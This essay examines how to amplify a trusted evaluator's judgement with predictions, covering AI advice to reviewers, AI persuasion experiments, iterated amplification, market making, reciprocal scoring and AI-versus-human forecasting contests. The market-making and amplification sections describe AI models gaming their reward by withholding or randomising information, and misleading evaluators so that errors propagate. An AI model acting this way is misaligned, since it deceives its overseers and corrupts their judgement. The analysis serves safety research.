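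If the adviser is already more accurate than the expert, the expert may have little to add. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human's predictions of how well new ventures would do with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no better than using the model's alone. The study combined finished predictions, so it doesn't show what would happen if the human and the model worked together. In general forecasting, people and machines are more evenly matched. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots.

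Markets can also combine human and algorithmic forecasts. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside algorithms on whether published findings would hold up in a repeat study. The algorithms had learned from 402 earlier repeat studies. The mixed markets generally did at least as well as markets of algorithms alone, except in marketing and education, but each of the six fields had only five test studies.

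Advice can make each member of a panel more accurate and still make the panel as a whole less accurate. Chakravorti and colleagues cite an experiment by Fügener and others in which AI advice had this effect on a crowd. Suppose three reviewers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.58. If they all consult the same model, the standard deviation of their individual errors might fall to 0.8, but their errors might also become correlated, with a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation for the average would then rise to 0.74. An organiser who shows notes to a panel could avoid some of this correlation by giving each member different notes.

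*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the largest trial with reviewers, in which a language model commented on more than 20,000 randomly chosen ICLR reviews about an hour after they were submitted. Reviewers could ignore the comments, and nobody used them to decide which papers to accept. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, 27% of the reviewers revised their reviews. The revised reviews were 80 words longer, and readers judged them more informative. This is a practical version of the first-verdict remedy, but the longer reviews weren't necessarily more accurate.

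### How easily AI can persuade people

These trials mostly used assistants that were trying to help, or that had an equally capable opponent. A predictor who profits from a particular verdict is more like a campaigner. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are, in four experiments with 6,923 people.

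In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about something else, while professional canvassers moved them by 6.9. Competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and preparing for about eight hours. The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, which raised their effect to 9.7 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

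The AI systems' advantage came largely from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted one to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, it made 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered much less, and people's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

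Samantha should be harder to mislead than these participants, who had little time to check facts and nothing to lose by being wrong. But she would still need to check the claims in a predictor's notes. At five minutes per claim, 37 claims would take her about three hours and 12 would take one hour. An organiser could therefore limit the notes to as many claims as she has time to check.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An organiser could therefore ask Samantha to rescore some papers months later without the notes. If her scores drifted back to her first impressions, the notes might have pushed her too far, or she might have forgotten a good argument.

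### Iterated amplification

Some AI safety proposals use the assisted judgement as the new target for prediction, then repeat the process. The best known is Christiano's *iterated distillation and amplification*. A person answers a question with help from a fast model (amplification), and a new model learns to predict those assisted answers (distillation). The person then uses the new model as the assistant in the next round.

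Suppose Samantha can spend one hour on a paper, and a model learns to predict her one-hour verdicts on papers and on narrower questions. She then spends an hour judging a new paper, during which she asks the model ten narrower questions, such as whether the statistics are sound. Her verdict now draws on the equivalent of 11 hours of judgement, one of her own and ten predicted. A second model learns to predict her 11-hour answers. If she asks that model ten questions during her hour on another paper, her verdict draws on the equivalent of 111 hours.

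The first assumption is that people can split hard questions into easier ones. The pieces must become simpler at each step, or nobody ever answers the question. If one person turns "what is 100 + 100?" into "what is 2 × 100?", and the next turns it back into "what is 100 + 100?", they can repeat this forever. Arithmetic has an obvious order from hard to easy, but many judgements about research don't. Judging whether a paper's argument is convincing may require seeing all of it at once. Ought explored amplification in a separate project on *factored cognition*, its term for solving a problem in small, separate pieces.

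The proposal also works only if errors do not grow from one round to the next. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake, and each answer is right only if two answers from the previous model are right. The first model is then right 98% of the time, the second 94%, the third 87%, the fourth 74% and the fifth 53%.

Redundancy could stop this. If Samantha asked for each piece in three different ways and took the majority answer, the error rate in this example would level off at about 2.3%, however many rounds she ran. That works only if the three answers go wrong independently, and answers from a single model often share the same mistake. Errors caused by persuasion would also persist. If a model misled Samantha in the second round, the third model would learn to predict her mistaken verdict and offer it to her as help.

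### Predicting the verdict after all the arguments

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed AI safety via market making, in which one model predicts what a person will finally believe and another tries to make that prediction wrong. The first model acts like a market maker quoting a price, and the second like a trader who can change what the contract is worth.

For a yes-or-no question, training runs as follows. The first model states a probability p₁ that the person will answer yes at the end. The second model shows an argument, the first gives a new probability p₂, and so on for several rounds. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability p\*. The first model's penalty for each of its predictions is

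−p\* log pₜ − (1 − p\*) log(1 − pₜ),

which is lowest when pₜ equals p\*. The second model's reward for each argument is |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the distance by which it moved the prediction.

Suppose the first model predicts a 70% chance that Samantha will endorse a paper. The second model points out a data error, the prediction falls to 30%, and the second model receives a reward of 0.40. It then shows that correcting the error barely changed the result. The prediction rises to 65%, for another reward of 0.35. If Samantha also settles on 65%, the first model is penalized for its predictions of 70% and 30%. With enough training, it should learn to account for both arguments and predict 65% from the start. The developers then discard the second model and use the first to answer questions.

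This would avoid the problem with blind audits, because the prediction would be about what Samantha would think once she knew about the error. The second model also has an incentive to rebut its own arguments, so she should see both sides. However, it must choose each argument only for its immediate effect. If it maximised its total reward, it could hold back information and release it a little at a time.

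A critic of the proposal doubted that training would ever settle on the truth. Suppose the question is how many of 1,000 coins landed heads. Both models have access to every coin, but Samantha sees only those the second model shows her and counts each of the others as half a head. If the second model always showed her every coin, the first model would immediately predict the correct total and never change it, so the second would get no reward. The second model can get some reward by choosing coins at random and sometimes showing none. The first model then can't predict which coins Samantha will see, and each new coin shifts its prediction by about half a head.

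Hubinger replied that the second model he had in mind would treat the current prediction as fixed and look for the argument that moves it most, rather than make itself unpredictable to spoil earlier predictions. The critic expected that training would not produce such a model. Hubinger agreed that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it, and wanted people to also check how the model works. The proposal depends on the model behaving this way, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that it will.

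The same critic thought market making would need far more of Samantha's time than debate. Suppose she has to judge the sum of 1,000 numbers but can only add two at a time. In a debate, the opponents could each claim a total for each half of the list, argue about a half where they differ, and repeat this until they reach a single number after about ten steps. In market making, she would need about 1,000 steps. Hubinger suggested that the second model could quote the first model's predictions for the two halves, so she would only have to add those two. But she would then have to trust predictions she can't check, and they could be circular in the same way as in iterated amplification.

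Practical work on the idea is at an early stage. Holmes built a small version with existing language models as a course project, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*. This version left out the training, so it doesn't test whether the predictions would stabilize. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the idea to groups of language models, which take turns updating a shared probability as they add evidence.

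## What can be done when no answer will ever be checked?

When nobody will ever check an answer, an organiser can pay forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. In the one large trial, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy. The main weakness is that trying to match others gives people a reason to leave out whatever only they know.

The schemes in earlier sections rely on some chance, however small, that an event or a judge like Samantha will settle the question. If that chance is zero, every forecast earns the same reward, no matter how carefully it was made.

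Some questions have answers that nobody will ever observe, such as how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a law that Congress never passed. An organiser can't hide such questions among checkable ones, because forecasters can tell which are which. If readers trust Samantha to study the question and give a verdict, ordinary audits still work and are the better choice. The methods below are for organisers who have no such person.

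### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed recruiting forecasters with excellent records and dividing them into two separate teams. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't see each other's answers, and they win a large prize only if all three agree.

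Each of the three answers is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone gives it, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie say 0, Anna loses the prize by saying anything else. The organiser doesn't know the right answer and can't tell whether Anna, Bob and Charlie put work into their answers.

One forecaster who always works hard removes the lazy equilibria. Suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, even if they don't know who. They can win only by giving the answer that modelling leads to, so they have to do the modelling too. This assumes that the prize is worth the work, and that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer.

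The result also depends on the all-or-nothing prize. When the payment depends on a team's median, one hard worker is not enough. If 11 people in a team of 12 say 0, the median is 0 whatever the twelfth person says, and members of the other team do best by saying 0 too. An organiser who pays by the median therefore needs most of the panel to work hard, so the choice of panel members matters a lot.

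Karger and colleagues also give a model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. A forecaster who reports f gets a total benefit of

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of the effort e. The number α measures how much she cares about the truth, and π measures the size of the prize. Her effort gives her a private estimate of θ with variance 1/e, so doubling the effort halves the variance.

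Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives her best forecast:

f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(f̄)] / (α + π).

Here E(θ) is her best estimate of the truth and E(f̄) is her best estimate of the others' average. Her forecast is a weighted average of the two. (The paper omits the division by α + π, which makes the weights sum to one.) Suppose the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth. If she believes that 200,000 people will die but expects the others' forecasts to average 160,000, she reports 170,000.

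In the model, she has no reason to shade her forecast like this. Each forecaster knows only their own private estimate, so hers is her best guess of both the truth and the others' average, and she reports it. A larger prize also makes more effort worthwhile. If every unit of effort costs the same, her best level of effort is proportional to the square root of α + π, so quadrupling that sum doubles her effort.

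### How accurate people were when paid to match

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, they asked people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants, to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity, people gave five estimates, which they thought had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being above the actual figure.

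After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual figures won $100 each. In another, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third group was unscored, and five of its members won $100 each in a random draw.

The main measure was the squared distance between a person's middle estimate and the actual figure, averaged over the ten questions. Karger and colleagues rescaled it so that the unscored group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and lower scores are better.

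| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Paid to match the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, both paid groups did better than the unscored group. The difference between the two paid groups was not significant (p = 0.40), but this doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. When means are compared instead of medians, paying for accuracy improved on the unscored group by 0.18 and paying for matching by 0.12. The gap of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as 0.19, which is about the whole estimated benefit of paying for accuracy.

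The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group when all five estimates counted (p = 0.03), but this measure is flawed because it favours narrow ranges. It adds up the squared distances between each estimate and the actual figure. Suppose a forecaster's five estimates of a temperature are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and the actual figure is 75. The total is 1,125. Someone who answered 80 five times would do better, with a total of 125, despite expressing certainty in a wrong figure.

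The accuracy group gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions, going by the median of each estimate. For new cases in India, its range was about 74,000 to 158,000, compared with 65,000 to 197,000 for the matching group. The width of the ranges may therefore explain some of the difference in scores.

The trial was also an easy test of matching. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that people were predicting what a separate panel of much better forecasters would say. Most could expect the panel to be closer to the truth than they were, so they had little reason to do anything but look for the right answer. In a real application, the two teams would be equally skilled.

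The instructions may also have helped. They told the matching group that superforecasters are very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. According to Lehmann, telling people that honest answers earn the most makes their answers more accurate, even when nobody explains how the payment works. In one experiment, people making real donations gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked hypothetically said they would give 77%. That figure fell to 47% when the experimenters said that honest answers would earn the most.

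In another experiment in Lehmann's review, participants received a full explanation of the payments but no such advice. They had to work out which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra tasks to draw marbles from that box as evidence. Those paid for a correct answer did the most tasks, those paid for agreeing with other people's answers did fewer, and those paid a fixed fee did the fewest.

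### Forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies

Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring for forecasts of how many lives various American policies would save, which can't be checked. Questions about the effects of policies need careful wording. Suppose a mask mandate cuts deaths by 10%, and the government will impose one only if the country is heading for 400,000 deaths instead of 200,000. A good forecaster would then expect 360,000 deaths with a mandate and 200,000 without one, which makes the mandate seem to increase deaths. To avoid this, Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if the government introduced each policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

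In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks on the questions. They estimated total COVID-19 deaths in 2020 with no change in policy, then under each of 11 single policies and two bundles of policies. For the first four days, each forecaster worked alone. After that, they could see and discuss their own team's forecasts, but the teams had no contact with each other.

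The forecasters expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, with a median estimate of 48,000. Their separate estimates for the three policies add up to 64,750, so they expected the benefits to overlap. They thought a $20 billion prize for a vaccine would save nobody that year.

Karger and colleagues had no true ranking to compare this with, so they looked at whether the two teams agreed. Their rankings of the 13 conditions had a correlation of 0.83. That is encouraging, but the forecasters relied partly on published models and news stories that both teams could read, so they could easily have agreed because they shared the same mistakes. Their forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked later, were much too low. The median forecast was about 280,000 for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021, but the United States reported about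 379,000 deaths in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

Karger and colleagues also compared the ranking with later research. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second to last. The ranking agreed less well with research on stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the most effective single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence that these orders worked. Karger and colleagues replied that the order in their study was considerably stricter than many of the recommendations and requirements Americans faced.

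In the 2021 Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander compared the ranking with what he considered the best study of such policies and found the order roughly right. He wrote that even a perfect match would not have impressed him much, because the forecasters might have found the same study and repeated its results.

### Why private information gets lost

Suppose everyone has read a published estimate that a policy would save 100,000 lives. Anna also does her own research, which points to 140,000, and the two sources deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 120,000, halfway between the published estimate and her own result.

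Now suppose Anna has to predict the average forecast of a large panel whose members have all read the published estimate, done their own research of the same quality, and answered honestly. Her best guess of the truth is 120,000, so she expects their research results to average 120,000. But each member will report the midpoint between their own result and the published estimate of 100,000. She should therefore predict an average of 110,000, which is only a quarter of the way from the published estimate to her own result.

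The problem gets worse if the others also want to match. If they all move a quarter of the way, Anna should move an eighth. If they move an eighth, she should move a sixteenth. The only forecast that nobody wants to change is the published estimate of 100,000. Everyone then repeats it, so nobody's private research affects the result.

Some private information survives if forecasters also care about the truth. With equally good public and private information, the model's equilibrium has each forecaster moving a fraction

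α / (2α + π)

of the way to their own result. This is a half with no prize, a third if the prize matters as much as the truth, and a fifth if it matters three times as much. The larger prize that was meant to buy more research therefore also makes people use less of what they find. Karger and colleagues' model avoids the problem only by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information.

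The theory behind this comes from *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002), which studied people who want to act correctly but also to act like everyone else. It showed that publishing more information can do harm if people also have their own sources, because everyone relies too heavily on what they know the others have seen. In the experiment in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, people gave more weight to a public signal than to a private one, but less than the theory predicts in equilibrium.

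The COVID-19 forecasters showed some of the same behaviour. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the average difference at 15%. Three forecasters said this was because the other team might not have their information. Seven said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

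Karger and colleagues call the 15% minimal, but 15% of 280,000 deaths is 42,000, almost as many as the best bundle was supposed to prevent. Shading would damage the ranking less if a forecaster shaded the forecasts with and without a policy by similar amounts, because the ranking depends on the difference between them.

The proposed solution to the problem of private information is to use large teams whose members share what they find. Suppose Anna has read an important article in an obscure language, and each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. If that team has 50 members, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so Anna can safely use the article.

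The chance that everyone misses the article depends heavily on the size of the team and each member's chance of finding it. It is 28% with a dozen members, as in the COVID-19 trial, and 61% with 50 members who each have a 1% chance. Even if one person finds the article, they still have to convince enough teammates to move the median.

Anna might also adjust her forecast because she thinks the other team is biased, for instance too optimistic about pandemics. Karger and colleagues argue that she has little reason to do this if everyone has a strong record. They suggest discouraging laziness by requiring visible contributions to the discussion and having outside judges reward the best explanations. They also suggest keeping the members' names secret and using more than two teams to prevent cheating, though Alexander doubted that this would stop a dedicated cheater.

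People can also learn to cheat without speaking to each other. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people received a signal, reported what it was, and were paid according to how their reports compared with other players' reports. Over many rounds, they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than the truth. People who were paid a fixed amount were more honest. But the game was unusually easy to exploit and honest reporting took no effort, so the experiment doesn't show that a fixed payment would be better for difficult forecasts.

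### Markets that settle themselves

In reciprocal scoring, Anna's private information doesn't help her because the people she is predicting never see it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, suggest showing it to them. Forecasters take turns to give a probability after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each turn, there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The final forecast then replaces the real answer, and everyone except the last k people receives

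r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

where q is the person's forecast, q₀ is the one before it and r is the final one. The last k people get a flat fee. Suppose a unit of score is worth $100 and Anna raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the market closes at 80%, she earns about $17. If it closes at 50%, she loses about $9.

This removes the reason to stay close to the published estimate. If Anna gave her honest forecast of 120,000 lives in a market like this, later forecasters could work out that her research had pointed to 140,000. They would combine that with their own evidence, which might move the forecast up or down. She can't predict which, so her best prediction of the final forecast is still 120,000.

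However, she can now take advantage of the later forecasters' trust. Moving the forecast from 50% to 70% earns her $8 if the market closes at 70%, but moving it to 90% earns her $37 if it closes at 90%. She might therefore exaggerate in the hope that they will follow her.

The flat fee for the last k people prevents this, because anyone whose pay depends on the final forecast then has at least k people after them, whose evidence outweighs the exaggeration. The required k depends on how much each person knows. Suppose everyone has one independent clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues' upper limit on the distortion then falls by about 8% with each additional person, so it takes 53 people to reduce it to a hundredth of its starting value. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 226.

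The design also discourages forecasters from agreeing just to avoid effort. Anna, Bob and Charlie could win the full prize by all saying 0, but in this market, someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone is rational, ignores risk, starts from the same beliefs, and has evidence that is independent of the others' once the true answer is given. Forecasters who read the same news don't meet the last condition. Later forecasters might treat two people's reactions to one article as separate pieces of evidence and become overconfident. In the model, everyone also gets their evidence without effort, so the proof doesn't show that the payments would be enough to make people do research.

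An organiser who has k trusted people can have them forecast last. The other forecasters would be predicting what trusted people will conclude after seeing all the forecasts, which is close to an audit. A single evaluator such as Samantha could replace them only if her own research gave her as much independent evidence as k ordinary forecasters have.

Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their design, and considered testing it the most important next step. Lehmann mentions one market on repeat studies in psychology that paid traders according to its final prices, because the studies took too long. None of the traders objected. But they had expected real results when they placed their bets, so this market doesn't show how people would trade if they knew from the start that no results would come.

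Some questions will eventually have an answer, but too far in the future for anyone to wait for it. In the same blog post, Astral Codex Ten discusses a reader's idea for forecasting whether America will have a higher GDP than China in 2100. Each market in a chain would pay out according to the price of the next one five years later, and the last would pay out according to the actual GDP figures. No trader would have to wait more than five years, but traders in every market except the last would be betting on other traders' opinions.

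### Bayesian truth serum and choice-matching

In Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, participants all answer at the same time and predict how everyone else will answer. They earn more for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of reviewers recommend publishing a paper, but the group predicted 20%. Saying "publish" then earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and saying "reject" earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. People who like a paper tend to expect more support for it than people who dislike it, so they expect "publish" to be more common than the group predicts. Honesty is therefore the best choice if the others are honest. But the original version needs a fixed list of answers and many participants with the same starting beliefs, and it has dishonest equilibria that can pay just as well.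 The payment rule is also so hard to explain that most experiments only told people that honesty would earn them more, so they tested the effect of that claim more than the effect of the rule.

*Choice-matching* instead links the uncheckable question to one whose answer will become known. Lehmann gives the example of asking both what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a certain fusion milestone by 2030. Each person's pay depends partly on their own forecast for 2030 and partly on the 2030 forecasts of people who gave the same answer for 2100. A sceptic who pretends to be optimistic about 2100 is grouped with people whose 2030 forecasts she expects to be worse.

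This works only if people's answers to the two questions are closely related. One study in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of the people surveyed thought that support for one went with support for the other, and 25% thought the opposite.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. He found the evidence for them limited and generally weak, and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He thinks simpler methods have a better chance of working, because a payment rule can't influence people who don't understand it. Reciprocal scoring has an advantage because "predict what the other team will say" is easy to explain.

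### Forecasting human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months forecasting risks to humanity. They worked alone at first and then in teams, where they tried to persuade each other.

It is especially hard to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions about extinction because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, nobody can collect a prize if humanity dies out. A forecaster who cares only about money should therefore say that the risk is zero. The tournament's organisers instead paid for persuasive arguments, for accurate forecasts of smaller events that might come first, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for correctly guessing what other participants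 would say.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had set out a plan for tournaments of this kind. Whenever forecasters answered a question that would take decades to settle, they would also predict the other team's median answer, so that they got feedback within days. The researchers called such scores a "silver standard" and wanted organisers to trust them only if they made forecasts less erratic, reduced bias, or helped to predict things that can be checked.

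Asking for both answers also preserves forecasters' private information. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% but expects the other team to say 1% can report both figures. However, only her prediction of the other team's answer earns a quick reward, so the organiser has to rely on her honesty for her own estimate.

The tournament also showed how much the choice of panel matters. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Someone paid to match the experts should therefore report a higher risk than someone paid to match the superforecasters, even if both believe the risk is the same. The two groups could also learn to predict each other's forecasts perfectly without getting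 any closer to agreement.

The two panels' short-term records don't show which one deserves more trust. The panels were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

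## How accurate is forecasting now, and what limits does that set?

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as professional human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. AI systems have done worse on questions about what would happen if some other event occurred, and there is hardly any evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made decades ahead.

When the questions are about the world, a forecasting record is the obvious way to choose the trusted evaluator whose judgement an organiser wants to amplify, so the organiser needs to know how reliably a record indicates skill. If a cheap system is already as accurate as the evaluator, people can use its forecasts directly instead of predicting the evaluator's.

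### Professionals against bots

Metaculus compares people with bots in a series of contests called FutureEval. The bots are programs that collect news about a question, pass it to one or more language models and submit a forecast. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest of early 2026, in which ten "Pros", whom Metaculus had chosen for their records on its site, forecast 99 questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

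Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it picked by their scores on 198 other questions. Using scores on the same 99 questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on them.

The bot team's score on a question is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score −22. Zero means that the teams did equally well. The table gives the average score in each contest, with Wilson's figure for the summer. The last column translates it into how much less probability the bots typically gave to what happened.

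| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – | 0.3% |

The Pros were clearly ahead of the bots in three of the four earlier contests, but in 2026 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Even so, nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

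Two details may have helped the bots a little. A Pro who answered on the first day and never updated had older news than the bots. The website also rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside a question's allowed range, so the bots weren't penalized for their worst answers.

Adding more bots made the team worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08 in the summer. An organiser should therefore be selective about whose predictions to combine.

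Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could pass its Pros by mid-2027. That projection seems to be based on single models that all receive the same standard prompt. The contest's best bots use more elaborate programs, which probably explains why they came close to the Pros sooner.

### Choosing a forecaster by track record

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup in which people and bots compete directly. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning system, and beat four start-ups that had raised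 more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval. Its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the scoring rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which suits programs that can update every forecast daily. Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the competing companies, compares wins by such programs to exhibition results. A season also has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with noisy probabilities beat one with perfect probabilities in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

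For example, suppose each of 50 unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time and another says 60%. If an event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07, and if it doesn't, the second's is better by 0.13. On average the first is ahead by 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question, but the standard deviation of the gap on a single question is 0.09. The second forecaster therefore has the better score after all 50 questions about 22% of the time. It would take about 340 questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

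Real contests have the same problem. Even after almost 300 questions, Metaculus could not clearly separate the spring's ten best bots from one another. An organiser who picks the leader of a large field will usually pick someone who has been both good and lucky. To find out how good, the organiser can do what Metaculus did with the bots and pick the forecaster using one set of questions, then measure their accuracy on another.

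Software can now produce long forecasting records quickly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write 1,499 questions based on news articles and on the reasoning behind revenue forecasts for large American companies, and later search the web for the answers. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four mistakes. About 29% of the questions resolved "yes", so forecasting 29% for every question would give a Brier score of about 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model, scored 0.179, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. In a separate test, splitting questions into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132.

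With so many questions, modest differences in skill become visible. But every question had to settle within about three months of being written, so the method produces long track records only for short-range forecasts.

### Superforecasters against a changing field

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from databases, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, and a program writes them from templates. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The published score, called the Brier Index, is

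100 × (1 − √B),

where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Always answering 50% gives a B of 0.25 and an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100.

According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, superforecasters were still more accurate than machines in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The median forecast from ordinary people ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier, when only the superforecasters ranked higher.

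The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were too close to the superforecasters in accuracy to tell apart. The best system, from Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The corresponding figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

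The superforecasters and the AI systems on ForecastBench answered different questions. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have settled. The AI systems answered later questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty.

For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the market price and adds the average for all market questions. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the August 2026 average for all market questions, 0.0769, gives a B of 0.0596 and an index of 75.6.

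The average changes as more questions settle, so the index can move without any new forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* correctly gave the superforecasters' index on market questions as 80.3 in April. By August it had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. An index score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other entries' scores on the same date.

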